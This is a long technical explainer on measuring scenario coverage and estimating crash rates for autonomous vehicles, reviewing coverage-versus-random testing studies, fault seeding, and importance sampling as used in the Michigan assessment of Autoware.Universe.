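According to NIST, research has found that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six factors, so testing all combinations of five to seven factors can provide high assurance. For the ten factors above, covering every combination of six takes at least 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 runs, which is a lot for a test track but not for a simulator. The guarantee applies only to the factors on the list. Each combination may also get just one test somewhere inside its bins, so engineers who use covering arrays still rely on the uniformity hypothesis.

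### Trees of features

A grid works poorly for features that make sense only in certain places. For example, a car can change lanes only if there is another lane. With three road types (junction, single-lane and multi-lane) and a lane change that either happens or doesn't, a grid has 3 × 2 = 6 cells, two of which are impossible. A tree that includes the lane change only under the multi-lane road has only the four possible classes.

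*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) uses such trees to measure the coverage of a set of recorded drives. A program checks each stretch of driving against logical rules to find its features. For example, a car counts as being at a junction if it is on a road belonging to the junction for at least 80% of the stretch. A pedestrian counts as crossing if they are in the car's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead of it. The combination of features determines the stretch's class, and coverage is the number of classes observed divided by the number the tree allows.

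The researchers tried this on 100 five-minute simulations in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians placed at random on one of three maps. They treated each vehicle in turn as the one under test, which gave them 113,767 stretches of driving totaling 1,104 hours. With the full tree, 3,702 classes never appeared. That is too many to read through, so they also listed pairs of features that never occurred together, such as overtaking and a red light, or a stop sign and heavy traffic. An engineer can review this shorter list and decide which gaps need tests.

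### Graphs of road users

A list of features becomes awkward when the number of road users varies. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes a moment of traffic as a graph. Each road user is a node, and a link between two nodes records that one is following the other, driving alongside it or coming the other way. The researchers link only road users within set distances, such as 100 metres for a car ahead in the same lane. They also leave out links that can be inferred from others, so a row of three cars needs no link between the first and the last.

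They then drew 18 small graphs of common situations, called archetypes, and used a program to search for each one inside the larger graphs. They compared 17,000 recorded scenes from Argoverse 2.0, a dataset collected in six American cities, with 2,050 scenes of simulated traffic from CARLA. One archetype is a cut-out at a junction, in which a car leaves its lane and exposes the car behind it to whatever is ahead. It appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. Since 0.3% is about six scenes, this situation would have counted as covered in a simple count of cells.

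The simulated traffic also had gaps within common archetypes. In scenes with one car ahead and another alongside, it contained very few neighbouring cars travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second (43 to 54 km/h), although the recordings contained many. The researchers report an overall "node coverage" of 62%, which presumably means that 38% of the road users did not fit any of the 18 archetypes.

Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to convert each graph into 192 numbers, which avoids drawing archetypes by hand. Similar graphs get similar numbers, so engineers can look for regions with many recorded scenes and few simulated ones. The researchers checked the method by comparing scenes with their nearest matches and by plotting the results, but did not calculate a coverage percentage from it. The method also doesn't label the gaps, so someone has to look at the scenes around each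 one to work out what is missing.

### What the vehicle can reach

*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) measures coverage using the vehicle's own sensor readings and movement. It calculates where the vehicle could physically go, given its speed and dynamics, and keeps only the sensor readings from that region. It then simplifies the shape of the region, and a test adds to coverage only if no earlier test produced the same simplified shape. For example, a different wall behind a car that is moving forward would add nothing, but a van parked just ahead would.

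The researchers tested the measure on two vehicles in two simulators and found that it correlated strongly with the number of crashes. Engineers using it do not have to list every kind of object in advance. But because it describes situations geometrically, a child and a postbox of the same size in the same place would presumably count as the same situation.

### Estimating coverage with a learned model

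Even with a good list of situations, a person or a program has to identify which ones occur in each drive. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human annotator needs 10 to 15 minutes per scene. At that rate, annotating the 90,000 scenes in their study, recorded by a fleet of self-driving vehicles, would take at least 15,000 hours.

The researchers took a list of 68 types of conflict, such as a car turning across another's path, from an American study of human driving. They trained a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, on 8,000 labelled scenes and had it label another 80,000. They then used most of these labels to train SCOUT, a much smaller neural network. SCOUT uses data that the vehicle's perception software has already computed from its sensors, rather than processing the camera images itself. It took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared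 with 69.4 for the larger model.

On 2,000 other scenes, SCOUT had an average F1 score of 0.80 and the larger model 0.84. F1 combines precision, the share of reported conflicts that are correct, with recall, the share of actual conflicts that the model reports. SCOUT's precision was 0.82, so nearly a fifth of the conflicts it reported were wrong. That may be acceptable for estimating how common a conflict is, but a single false report is enough to mark an empty cell as covered. Rare conflicts are the most affected because there may be no correct reports of them.

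The scores also depend on the reference labels, which came mostly from an automatic program that the researchers treated as a human annotator. SCOUT can also inherit mistakes from the larger model. Because the list of conflicts comes from human driving, tests could cover all of it and still miss situations that only a self-driving vehicle gets into.

### What a coverage percentage leaves out

Schallau and colleagues calculated coverage for the same 1,104 hours of driving with several lists of features:

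| Features in the list | Classes observed |
|---|---|
| Road layout, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing in different conditions | over 90% |
| Relations to other road users | 72% |
| Road layout and relations to other road users | 48% |
| All of the features | 26% |

All of these figures are correct, so a coverage percentage means little without the list of situations it was measured against. The easiest way to get a high percentage is to leave out whatever is hard to test. If tests cover all 60 cells of the junction example in daylight, adding darkness as a second lighting condition cuts coverage from 100% to 50%, even though the tests are the same.

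Coverage cannot be expressed as a percentage when the number of possible situations is unknown. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) discusses a measure that counts different sequences of manoeuvres, but nobody knows how many sequences are possible. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) also warns that even unlimited data may not give full coverage if the collection strategy is inadequate, as when a fleet never drives in the places where a situation occurs.

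The basic formula also gives every cell the same weight, however often it occurs. In the list that combines road layout with other road users, Schallau and colleagues observed 175 classes, and 15 of these accounted for 85,120 of the 113,767 stretches. Testing only those 15 would cover 9% of the observed classes but 75% of the stretches.

Neither weighting cells by how often they occur nor counting them equally is enough for safety. Weighting by frequency favours uneventful driving. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* instead aims for an almost even spread of tests over all situations, which ensures that rare ones get tested. Random driving may miss them. For instance, randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts sufficiently, according to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). But an even spread also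 gives harmless rare situations as many tests as dangerous ones.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) adds probabilities to the grid. Four yes-or-no factors define 16 situations for its robot: whether it must pass through a door, and whether an obstacle, a person or another robot is present. When none of the four is present, the robot has an 85% chance of staying in that situation at the next step and a 3% chance of detecting a person. Half of the 16 situations include a person, so tests spread evenly across them would involve people far more often than that 3% suggests. The researchers also estimate the probability of a collision in each situation, which shows where extra tests would be worthwhile.

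Engineers can build such priorities into the coverage measure itself. *WM-Cov* (2026), which is about testing in simulators that resemble learned world models, uses

Cov = α Σ w<sub>d</sub> Cov<sub>d</sub> + (1 − α) Cov<sub>pair</sub>

Here Cov<sub>d</sub> is the coverage of one category, such as driving conditions or type of behaviour, and w<sub>d</sub> is its weight. Cov<sub>pair</sub> is the coverage of selected pairs of categories, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Teams must choose the weights by judgement, and two teams with different weights would calculate different coverage from the same tests.

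Weighting all aspects equally is also a judgement about their importance. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* rates methods of generating scenarios on six aspects, each from 0.10 to 1.00, and averages the ratings. One aspect is the presence of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. A method with the lowest rating on that aspect and the highest on the other five would still score 0.85.

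Engineers can also use probabilities to help decide which cells to leave out, but the estimates may be wrong, especially for rare situations. Alexander and colleagues therefore recommend a wide margin. For a safety target of one in a million, they suggest that engineers might ignore a situation only if its estimated probability is below one in 100 million.

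## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Covering more situations takes time and computing power, so engineers need to know whether the extra tests find more faults. They can't check this directly on ordinary software, because nobody knows how many faults it contains. Researchers therefore use *fault seeding*. They insert known faults into the software, test it with two or more methods, and compare how many each method reveals for the same effort.

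The choice of defects can decide the result of a comparison between testing methods. Obvious defects are no use because every method will find them. Defects that don't resemble programmers' real mistakes may favour a method that would do worse in practice.

Researchers at the University of York, where situation coverage originated, published three comparisons of this kind between 2019 and 2023. Coverage had a very slight advantage in the first, and random generation did better in the other two.

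### 216 kinds of map

In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) built a simple world of straight roads, T-junctions and dead ends, with parked and moving cars. The car under test had to find a target without hitting anything, leaving the road or crossing into the other lane for no reason.

They described each map by three distances: from the car's starting point to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the junction before it. Dividing each distance into six levels gave 6<sup>3</sup> = 216 cells.

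The coverage-guided method generated maps at random but ran a map only if its cell was still empty. It generated 20,000 maps and discarded more than 99% of them. The random method ran every map it generated and had the same total computing time. The researchers repeated the comparison five times.

Of the 20 faults written, the study used only the seven that were easiest to trigger. One slightly displaced the points the car steers towards, another halved the range at which it could see road markings, and a third made it look for obstacles only straight ahead while overtaking. Each selected map was run once with each fault.

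| Average result | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells filled | about 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | 27% | 20% |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

The coverage-guided method filled more than twice as many cells as the random one, but both found every fault. It found slightly more faults per map but ran fewer maps. In the same time, random generation produced about 980 detections and the coverage-guided method about 860, calculated by multiplying the number of maps by the faults per map.

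The advantage of the coverage-guided maps may also come more from distance than from variety. To fill all the cells, the coverage-guided method needed some maps with a distant target, and a car has more chances to go wrong on a long journey. The two faults that affect overtaking fit this explanation. Coverage-guided runs revealed them 16 percentage points more often than random runs did, compared with 3 to 6 points for the other faults.

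Hawkins and Alexander also varied the number of candidate maps to get coverage between 38% and 68%, and measured the share of runs that revealed a fault. Coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in that share (r<sup>2</sup> = 0.17). This is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks, because filling more cells raises the share only if the new cells are more dangerous than the old ones, and it could reveal new kinds of fault without changing the share.

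### Two studies at a junction

For *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander used the more realistic CARLA simulator. Their car had one camera and a neural network to detect other vehicles. The car braked if the network detected a vehicle with enough confidence, and the vehicle was close enough and near enough to the centre of the image. In every run, a second car met the first at a T-junction. The two cars could take twelve combinations of routes, and eight conditions, such as fog and road friction, had six bins each.

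The coverage-guided generator counted how often it had used each value and favoured the ones it had used least. The random generator chose values without regard to past use. For each method, Tahir and Alexander ran 100 situations without a seeded fault, then reran them with each of three seeded faults and attributed the extra crashes to that fault.

| Seeded fault | Crashes, random (extra) | Crashes, coverage-guided (extra) |
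|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Car brakes only if the network is at least 95% confident | 69 (39) | 58 (28) |
| Car ignores vehicles away from the centre of the image | 54 (24) | 51 (21) |
| Car brakes only for vehicles that are extremely close | 40 (10) | 37 (7) |

Both methods revealed all three faults, but random generation triggered each more often. Over the 300 runs with faults, random generation produced 163 crashes and the coverage-guided method produced 146. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so the result is stronger evidence that coverage guidance has no large advantage than that random generation is better.

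Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that these faults were too easy to find, and expected coverage to do better than random testing on subtler ones. They kept the method and made each fault milder. The normal car needed 70% confidence to brake, Tahir and Alexander's faulty car needed 95%, and the new faulty car needed 80%. The new car watched a strip covering 60% of the image instead of 30%, and braked at 1.5 metres instead of 1, compared with the normal 2.5.

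Random generation still revealed more overall, although the two methods were about equal on the second fault. With the third fault, the coverage-guided tests produced 27 crashes, fewer than with no fault. Proma and Alexander suggest that the car's simple software and single camera may be responsible. This fault had too small an effect to stand out from the other crashes, so it was little use for comparing the methods.

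### Why coverage did not win

The subtler faults only partly test whether the first ones were too easy, because they are harder to notice but still affect the car almost everywhere. A car that needs 80% confidence before it brakes is worse at every junction and in all weather. Situation coverage is meant to find faults such as ignoring the length of lorries, which matter only when a lorry is turning in a particular place. The closest examples in these studies are Hawkins and Alexander's two overtaking faults, where coverage had its largest lead.

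The software under test was also immature. In the first study, about a third of runs ended in an accident even with no fault seeded. The researchers counted a fault as found if the faulty code had run and an accident happened, even when something else caused the accident. A harmless fault could therefore have been counted as found in about a third of runs, so they had to leave out 13 of their 20 faults, which made the comparison easier for both methods. They expect coverage to be more useful for mature software, whose remaining faults depend on several features of a situation or on a particular sequence of events. None of the three comparisons tested such software.

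Another possible reason is that the researchers measured coverage of the wrong variables. Hawkins and Alexander chose their three distances mostly because they were easy to implement, and very different maps can fall in the same cell. In the junction study, the crash rate did not rise as the road became more slippery, so spreading tests evenly over levels of friction was unlikely to reveal much. Standing water on the road did matter, because it interfered with the camera.

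The random generator at the junction may also have covered nearly as much as the other generator. If it chose the twelve route combinations with equal probability, the chance that 100 runs would miss any of them was about 0.2%. Neither generator could cover more than a small fraction of the 12 × 6<sup>8</sup> (about 20 million) combinations of all the factors. Tahir and Alexander were therefore comparing a very even spread of tests with a slightly uneven one.

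Random testing is also good at finding common faults. In the first study, a random map revealed 4.5 of the seven faults on average, or 64%. Ten random maps would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing a fault that shows up in 64% of maps. Spreading tests out matters only if failures occupy regions small enough to fit into the gaps between random tests. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) gives the usual argument for spreading them out, which is that failures often form strips or blocks in the space of situations, and purely random tests can miss them.

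Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use a simple model to work out when each approach is better. Suppose that a system has one fault, which causes failures in only one of n cells. A tester has t runs and either draws them all from realistic traffic or divides them equally among the cells. The probability of missing the fault is

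random: (1 − q)<sup>t</sup>

equal shares: (1 − d)<sup>t/n</sup>

Here q is the share of all traffic situations in which the system fails, and d is the share of situations within the faulty cell in which it fails. If the tester finds the fault and repairs it completely, the failure probability falls to zero; otherwise it stays at q.

Dividing test runs equally among situations finds some faults more often than random sampling at real-world frequencies, and others less often. Suppose there are 600 runs and 60 combinations of junction shape and road user, so that an equal division gives each combination ten runs. If the car fails in only one combination, which makes up one in 1,000 real situations, and fails in half of those, random sampling misses the fault 74% of the time and equal division about 0.1% of the time. If that combination instead makes up a fifth of real situations and the car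 fails in 1% of them, random sampling misses the fault 30% of the time and equal division 90%, because only ten of the 600 equally divided runs test that combination.

Testing every cell equally is better when the faulty cell makes up less than 1/n of traffic (here 1/60), and random testing is better when it makes up more. The York results don't test this prediction directly, since the random generators in those experiments did not imitate real traffic. But the model explains why coverage has no general advantage, even when the cells are well chosen.

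### What a fault count leaves out

Tahir and Alexander argue that coverage has a benefit that fault counts don't measure. They spread their tests evenly across route combinations, whereas random generation gave a 100% failure rate for some combinations that it had rarely tested. An engineer who wants to know which turns the car handles badly would have more reason to trust the failure rates from the evenly spread tests.

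The argument is sound, but the experiment was small. Spreading 100 runs evenly gives each combination about eight. If the car crashes in three of them, the true crash rate for that turn could plausibly be from 9% to 76%.

Coverage can also contribute to a *safety case*, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use, because a coverage record at least shows which situations have been tested. Proma and Alexander compare coverage with an earlier York method that searched for the most dangerous situations it could find. They think it would be hard to argue from the results of such a search that the testing had been thorough, because the search may return repeatedly to the same dangerous area.

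High coverage does not show how safe a system is. Zhao and colleagues point out that the probability of a crash remains unknown even after tests reach 100% coverage. There is also no agreed amount of coverage that counts as thorough. Practitioners from several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), reported no established method for deciding when they had covered enough scenarios.

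The number of faults found is also an imperfect measure of safety because it treats all faults alike. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. In a fault-seeding experiment, a method that found many such faults would score higher than one that found a single fault likely to cause a failure within five years, but it would improve safety less.

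### Wandering pedestrians

Coverage can also rise with the wrong kind of variety. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) studied the range of behaviour shown by simulated pedestrians. Franco-Vivo used the same kind of road as Chance and colleagues, and called a test interesting if it set up the kind of avoidable collision they wanted. There were six types of pedestrian, in groups of one to five. Some moved at random, some crossed when the car came near, and others used Q-learning to choose their actions.

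The random pedestrians had by far the highest coverage of actions because they wandered erratically. But a single random pedestrian produced an interesting test only 3.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for one trained with Q-learning. With five pedestrians, the rates were 22.8% and 40.2%.

The coverage scores depended partly on the test procedure. Each test ended as soon as it became interesting, so pedestrians who quickly got in the car's way had less time to do anything else. A trained pedestrian took about seven times as much computing time as a random one, which more than cancels its fourfold lead if the pedestrians account for most of the computing time. In a detailed simulator, where the car and its sensors are much slower to run, the trained pedestrian would probably be the better choice.

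Franco-Vivo seeded no faults and did not count how many tests the car passed. His experiment shows that tests can reach high coverage even when few of them are useful, but it does not show which pedestrians would reveal more faults.

### A drone in a mine

In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) criticised earlier studies for choosing their seeded faults unsystematically. They tested a simulated drone that surveys a mine, and derived its faults from the guidewords of HAZOP, a standard method of hazard analysis. Engineers apply words such as "late" or "more" to each part of a system and ask what would happen. "Late" became a three-second delay in detecting a person, "unintended" became a false collision warning every 20 seconds, and "more" became a larger distance from the goal at which the drone counted as having reached it.

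Five yes-or-no factors gave 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 situations: whether the route turned a corner, whether an obstacle was in the way, whether the drone had to fly near a wall, whether the mine was dark, and whether a person was present. All three faults led to a safety violation. In one case, the drone failed to slow down for a person, and in the other two it crashed. The researchers did not compare their tests with a random method, so the study shows that the tests can reveal such faults but not that coverage helped.

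The tests also revealed a problem that nobody had seeded. In total darkness, the drone flew part of the route and then hit a bar. The researchers found this because they had listed darkness as a condition.

In *Targeting the Right Situations*, Proma (2026) returned to the comparison with random testing, using the same simulator. She made five faulty versions of the flight software, known as mutants, and ran each one ten times with each method. One method picked situations at random. The other used expert rules to score the risk of each situation, such as flying through a narrow tunnel in poor light, and ran only those that scored above 0.7. The risk-guided tests detected a fault in 48 of 50 runs (96%) and the random tests in 12 (24%).

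This difference is much larger than in any of the earlier studies, but it supports looking for danger rather than covering every situation, since the winning method skips all the low-risk ones. The difference is smaller when measured in distinct faults, because random testing found four of the five. The paper reports no runs of the unmodified software in the high-risk situations, so some of the 48 detections may be crashes that would have happened anyway, like the one in the dark.

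### Duplicate and unfair failures

All these comparisons depend on what counts as a failure. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue that many published failure counts are misleading. One example is DoppelTest, which puts the driving system under test in control of every vehicle. It generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents, but only four of those were distinct. The rest repeated the same four with changes to objects that didn't affect how the car should drive.

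The count comes from an earlier study by the same researchers and covers only this tool, so it is not a general rate of duplication. But it shows how misleading a total can be, since 52 accidents sound 13 times as informative as four. Measuring coverage doesn't automatically prevent this, because if the definition of a cell includes the irrelevant objects, the duplicates fall into different cells and raise the coverage percentage.

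Other failures are unfair, because the car under test could not reasonably have prevented them. The researchers collected counts of accidents for which it was not to blame:

- 151 of 192 for a tool called AV-Fuzzer
- 10 of 31 for another called DriveFuzz
- 25 of 104 on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark

For one method, which moved the other vehicles at constant speed from random positions, the figure was all 1,109. The York junction studies have the same problem on a smaller scale, because their crash totals include runs in which the other car suddenly turned into the car under test.

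A test can also fill a coverage cell but be too easy to reveal a fault. Suppose two cars approach a merging point at the same speed and can collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. If the distances differ by 15 metres, even a car that doesn't detect the other or slow down will pass the test.

The earlier study, *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), reports a failure that a coarse grid could easily miss. The researchers had Apollo, Baidu's driving system, join a main road from a standstill as another car approached, and ran extra tests around the distance at which Apollo switched from waiting to going. With plenty of room on the main road, Apollo waited safely when the other car started 85 metres from the merging point, and went ahead safely when it started at 95. At 90 metres, Apollo pulled out just as the other car arrived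 and hit its side.

The crash also depended on the space beyond the merging point. With the other car at 90 metres, Apollo merged safely when it had only 5 to 30 metres of free road ahead, but crashed when it had 90 metres or more. In the researchers' later tests, five of the eight driving systems did not consistently pass easier versions of tests they had passed, although testers often assume that a system will. For Apollo, testing only the edges of a bin from 85 to 95 metres for the other car's distance would have produced two passes and missed the crash at 90 metres.

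## Estimating failure rates by random and importance sampling

Apollo's crash at 90 metres showed that a driving system could fail in one situation, but not how often that situation arises on real roads. To compare a self-driving car with human drivers, engineers need a failure rate, such as crashes per million miles. The simplest way to estimate this rate is plain Monte Carlo sampling from a realistic model of traffic.

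### How many crashes an estimate needs

Suppose that each run ends in a crash with probability p and that no run affects another. Score a run 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. If m of the n runs end in a crash, the average score is the estimate of p:

p̂ = m ÷ n

A single score has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is therefore √(p(1 − p)/n). An error of one in a million is small if p is one in a hundred but large if p is two in a million, so engineers divide the standard error by p:

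relative error = √((1 − p)/(np))

When crashes are rare, 1 − p is almost 1, so the relative error is about one divided by the square root of np, the expected number of crashes. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 crashes, however rare they are, and reducing it to 5% takes about 400.

Human drivers in Michigan have about 3 crashes per million miles, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used. If each mile counts as a run, p is 0.000003, and estimating it with a 10% relative error takes about 33 million miles. To be 95% sure that the estimate is within 10% of the true rate, a tester would need almost four times as many. A car that crashes a tenth as often as a human driver would need ten times as many miles for the same relative precision.

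Waymo's robotaxis have driven enough miles for such an estimate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on about 64 crashes, so its relative error is about 12.5%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.6, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference from human drivers.

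The estimates for single cities are less certain. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but IIHS cautioned that the sample there was small. An estimate for a city with only four crashes would have a relative error of 50%.

The rate also depends on what counts as a crash. Companies have to report incidents that ordinary drivers might never mention to the police. The institute estimated that a reasonable person would probably have reported only 22% of the 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles. Comparing all 736 with police records of human drivers' crashes would therefore overstate the automated vehicles' relative crash rate by a factor of between four and five, and driving more miles would not correct this error.

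### When no crash occurs

If none of the runs ends in a crash, the estimate is zero and the formula for relative error is no help. Testers can still work out how high the crash rate could be. The chance of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−np</sup> when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound is

p ≤ 3/n

A million miles without a crash would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that a car crashes no more than 3 times per million miles, about the human rate. But a car that crashes half as often as a human driver has only a 22% chance of completing a million miles without a crash. After one crash, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the car needs about 1.6 million miles in total, with no further crash, to support the same claim.

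Both formulas assume that the car and the conditions stay the same throughout. Strictly speaking, a new version of the software is a new system, so a tester who adds its miles to the old version's is assuming that the update did not make the car more dangerous.

### The mileage argument

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) summarise the answer in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* as hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

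The range is so wide because some claims need much more evidence than others. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If each mile counts as one run, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a death rate no higher than this. To estimate that rate with a 10% error, it needs to observe 100 deaths, which takes 10 billion miles. To show that its cars are 5% safer than human drivers, it needs an error of about 2.5%, which takes about 1,600 deaths, or 160 billion miles.

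Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive put Waymo's autonomous mileage above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), which does not specify whether all of those miles were driven without a human driver.

One company has therefore reached the lower end of the 2016 range, which is enough to compare injuries. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo calculates that its cars have been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been in the same five metropolitan areas. It does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Even 271.3 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about the human rate.

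The mileage argument still applies to any new system, because its makers need an estimate before they put it on the road. Simulation makes the miles safer and cheaper but does not reduce the number needed. Feng and colleagues tested two driving programs in simulated motorway traffic, using runs of 400 metres. With plain sampling, the estimates reached the desired precision after 43.9 million runs for one program and 141 million for the other, or about 11 million and 35 million miles, nearly all of them uneventful.

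### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed. Let P(x) be the probability of run x in real traffic, and let I(x) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The crash probability is the sum, over all possible runs,

p = Σ I(x) P(x)

The tester now draws runs from a different distribution, q(x), in which dangerous runs are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

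p = Σ I(x) [P(x)/q(x)] q(x)

This is the average of I(x) × P(x)/q(x) when the runs come from q. The ratio w(x) = P(x)/q(x) is the *weight* of a run, and the estimate from n runs is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(x<sub>i</sub>) I(x<sub>i</sub>)

If the test makes a run 500 times more likely than it is in traffic, a crash in that run counts as one five-hundredth of a crash. The estimate is exactly right on average, provided q(x) is above zero for every run that could occur in traffic and end in a crash.

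If a cut-in occurs in 1 run per 1,000 and causes a crash 1% of the time, and nothing else causes crashes, the crash probability is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Estimating this probability with a 10% relative error by plain sampling requires 100 crashes, and therefore about 10 million runs.

If the simulator instead produces a cut-in in half of all runs, each run with a cut-in has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. In 20,000 runs there are about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The weighted crashes add up to 100 × 0.002 = 0.2, and dividing by 20,000 gives the correct crash rate of 1 in 100,000. The relative error is still about 10%, because the estimate is again based on 100 crashes, but the tester needs only one five-hundredth as many runs.

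If every run included a cut-in, about 10,000 runs would be enough. But those runs could not reveal a crash that happens without a cut-in.

In theory, if q contained only the runs that end in a crash, in the same proportions as in traffic, every run would have a weight of p and a single run would give the answer. Constructing this distribution requires knowing p and every crash in advance, so testers approximate it by guessing what is dangerous, and a better guess saves more runs.

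### From one manoeuvre to a whole drive

The cut-in example contains one random event, but in a drive of several minutes, dozens of vehicles make decisions every second. Feng and colleagues write the probability of such a run as a product over time steps:

P(x) = P(s(0)) × Π P(u(k) | s(k))

Here s(k) is the position and speed of every vehicle at step k, and u(k) is the surrounding vehicles' next actions, which are assumed to depend only on s(k). The weight of a run is also a product, with one factor P/q for every decision whose probability the tester changed.

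Multiplying many factors makes the weights spread out quickly. Suppose each factor averages 1 and its square averages 1.2. The squared weight then averages about 6 after ten changed decisions and about 83 million after 100. A few runs have huge weights while almost all the others contribute almost nothing, so the estimate is as erratic as if the tester had made only a few runs.

Feng and colleagues deal with this by changing as few decisions as possible. Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles for a short time, so their program changes the behaviour of one vehicle, and only at moments when it could endanger the car under test. All other decisions keep their natural probabilities, so they contribute a factor of 1. For the two driving programs in their experiment, the method changed 1.7% and 1.5% of the manoeuvres made by nearby vehicles.

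Importance sampling reduced the number of runs needed from 43.9 million to 87,400 for one program and from 141 million to 23,200 for the other, and the crash rates agreed with those from plain sampling. The second program crashes about once in 6 million runs of natural traffic but crashed in 4.6% of the altered runs. Without the weights, a tester would have overestimated its crash rate by a factor of almost 300,000.

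### The Michigan assessment, step by step

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a two-part assessment method built on this work. They applied it to Autoware.Universe, the open-source driving system used in the cut-in tests described earlier. Their crash-rate test, called the Driving Intelligence Test, runs on a simulated copy of the university's Mcity test track, which includes traffic lights, roundabouts and a stretch of urban main road.

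It starts with a model of human traffic. According to the May 2025 version of the study, also by Liu and colleagues, the simulated drivers follow standard rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes, with settings fitted to recorded driving. Drivers who follow these rules never crash, so the researchers added human error. At each time step, a simulated driver has some chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead to a dangerous cut-in or a failure to give way.

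They then adjusted the error probabilities until the simulated crashes resembled the real ones. Liu and colleagues, in Part I, give the predicted frequency of crash type k as

R̂<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> A<sub>k,i</sub> I<sub>i</sub>

where A<sub>k,i</sub> is the contribution of error type i to that kind of crash and I<sub>i</sub> is the factor by which the researchers scale the error's probability. A program chooses the factors, each between 0.5 and 2, that bring the predictions closest to the real frequencies. The formula assumes that doubling an error doubles the crashes it causes, which holds only for small changes, so the researchers run the simulation again and repeat the adjustment. The finished model produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had used the Michigan crash data to tune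 the model.

Next, the program looks for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash. For every manoeuvre u that a nearby vehicle could make in state s, it calculates

V(u | s) = P(u | s) × P(crash | s, u)

A vehicle's *criticality*, C(s), is the sum of V over all its manoeuvres. Suppose a car in the next lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting in, and a cut-in would cause a crash 1% of the time. Its criticality is 0.00001. A car ahead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of braking hard, which would cause a crash 5% of the time, so its criticality is 0.000005. The program selects the car in the next lane, even though hard braking by the car ahead would be more dangerous if it happened.

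The testers have to guess the crash probability in this formula because they treat Autoware.Universe as a black box and cannot know how it will react. They use a model of a human driver in its place. A poor guess makes the test slower but does not by itself bias the result, since the weights correct for whatever probabilities the program used.

The program then changes how the selected vehicle behaves. Part I describes the new behaviour as a weighted average of natural driving and driving that favours dangerous manoeuvres, but the printed equation contains only the dangerous part, multiplied by a factor ε of 3,000. The probabilities of all the manoeuvres would then add up to 3,000 instead of 1. Feng and colleagues, whose method Part I cites, give the correct mixture:

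q(u | s) = ε P(u | s) + (1 − ε) V(u | s)/C(s)

The vehicle drives naturally with probability ε. Otherwise, it chooses among the manoeuvres that could cause a crash, with probability proportional to V. Feng and colleagues tried ε values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and recommended 0.5.

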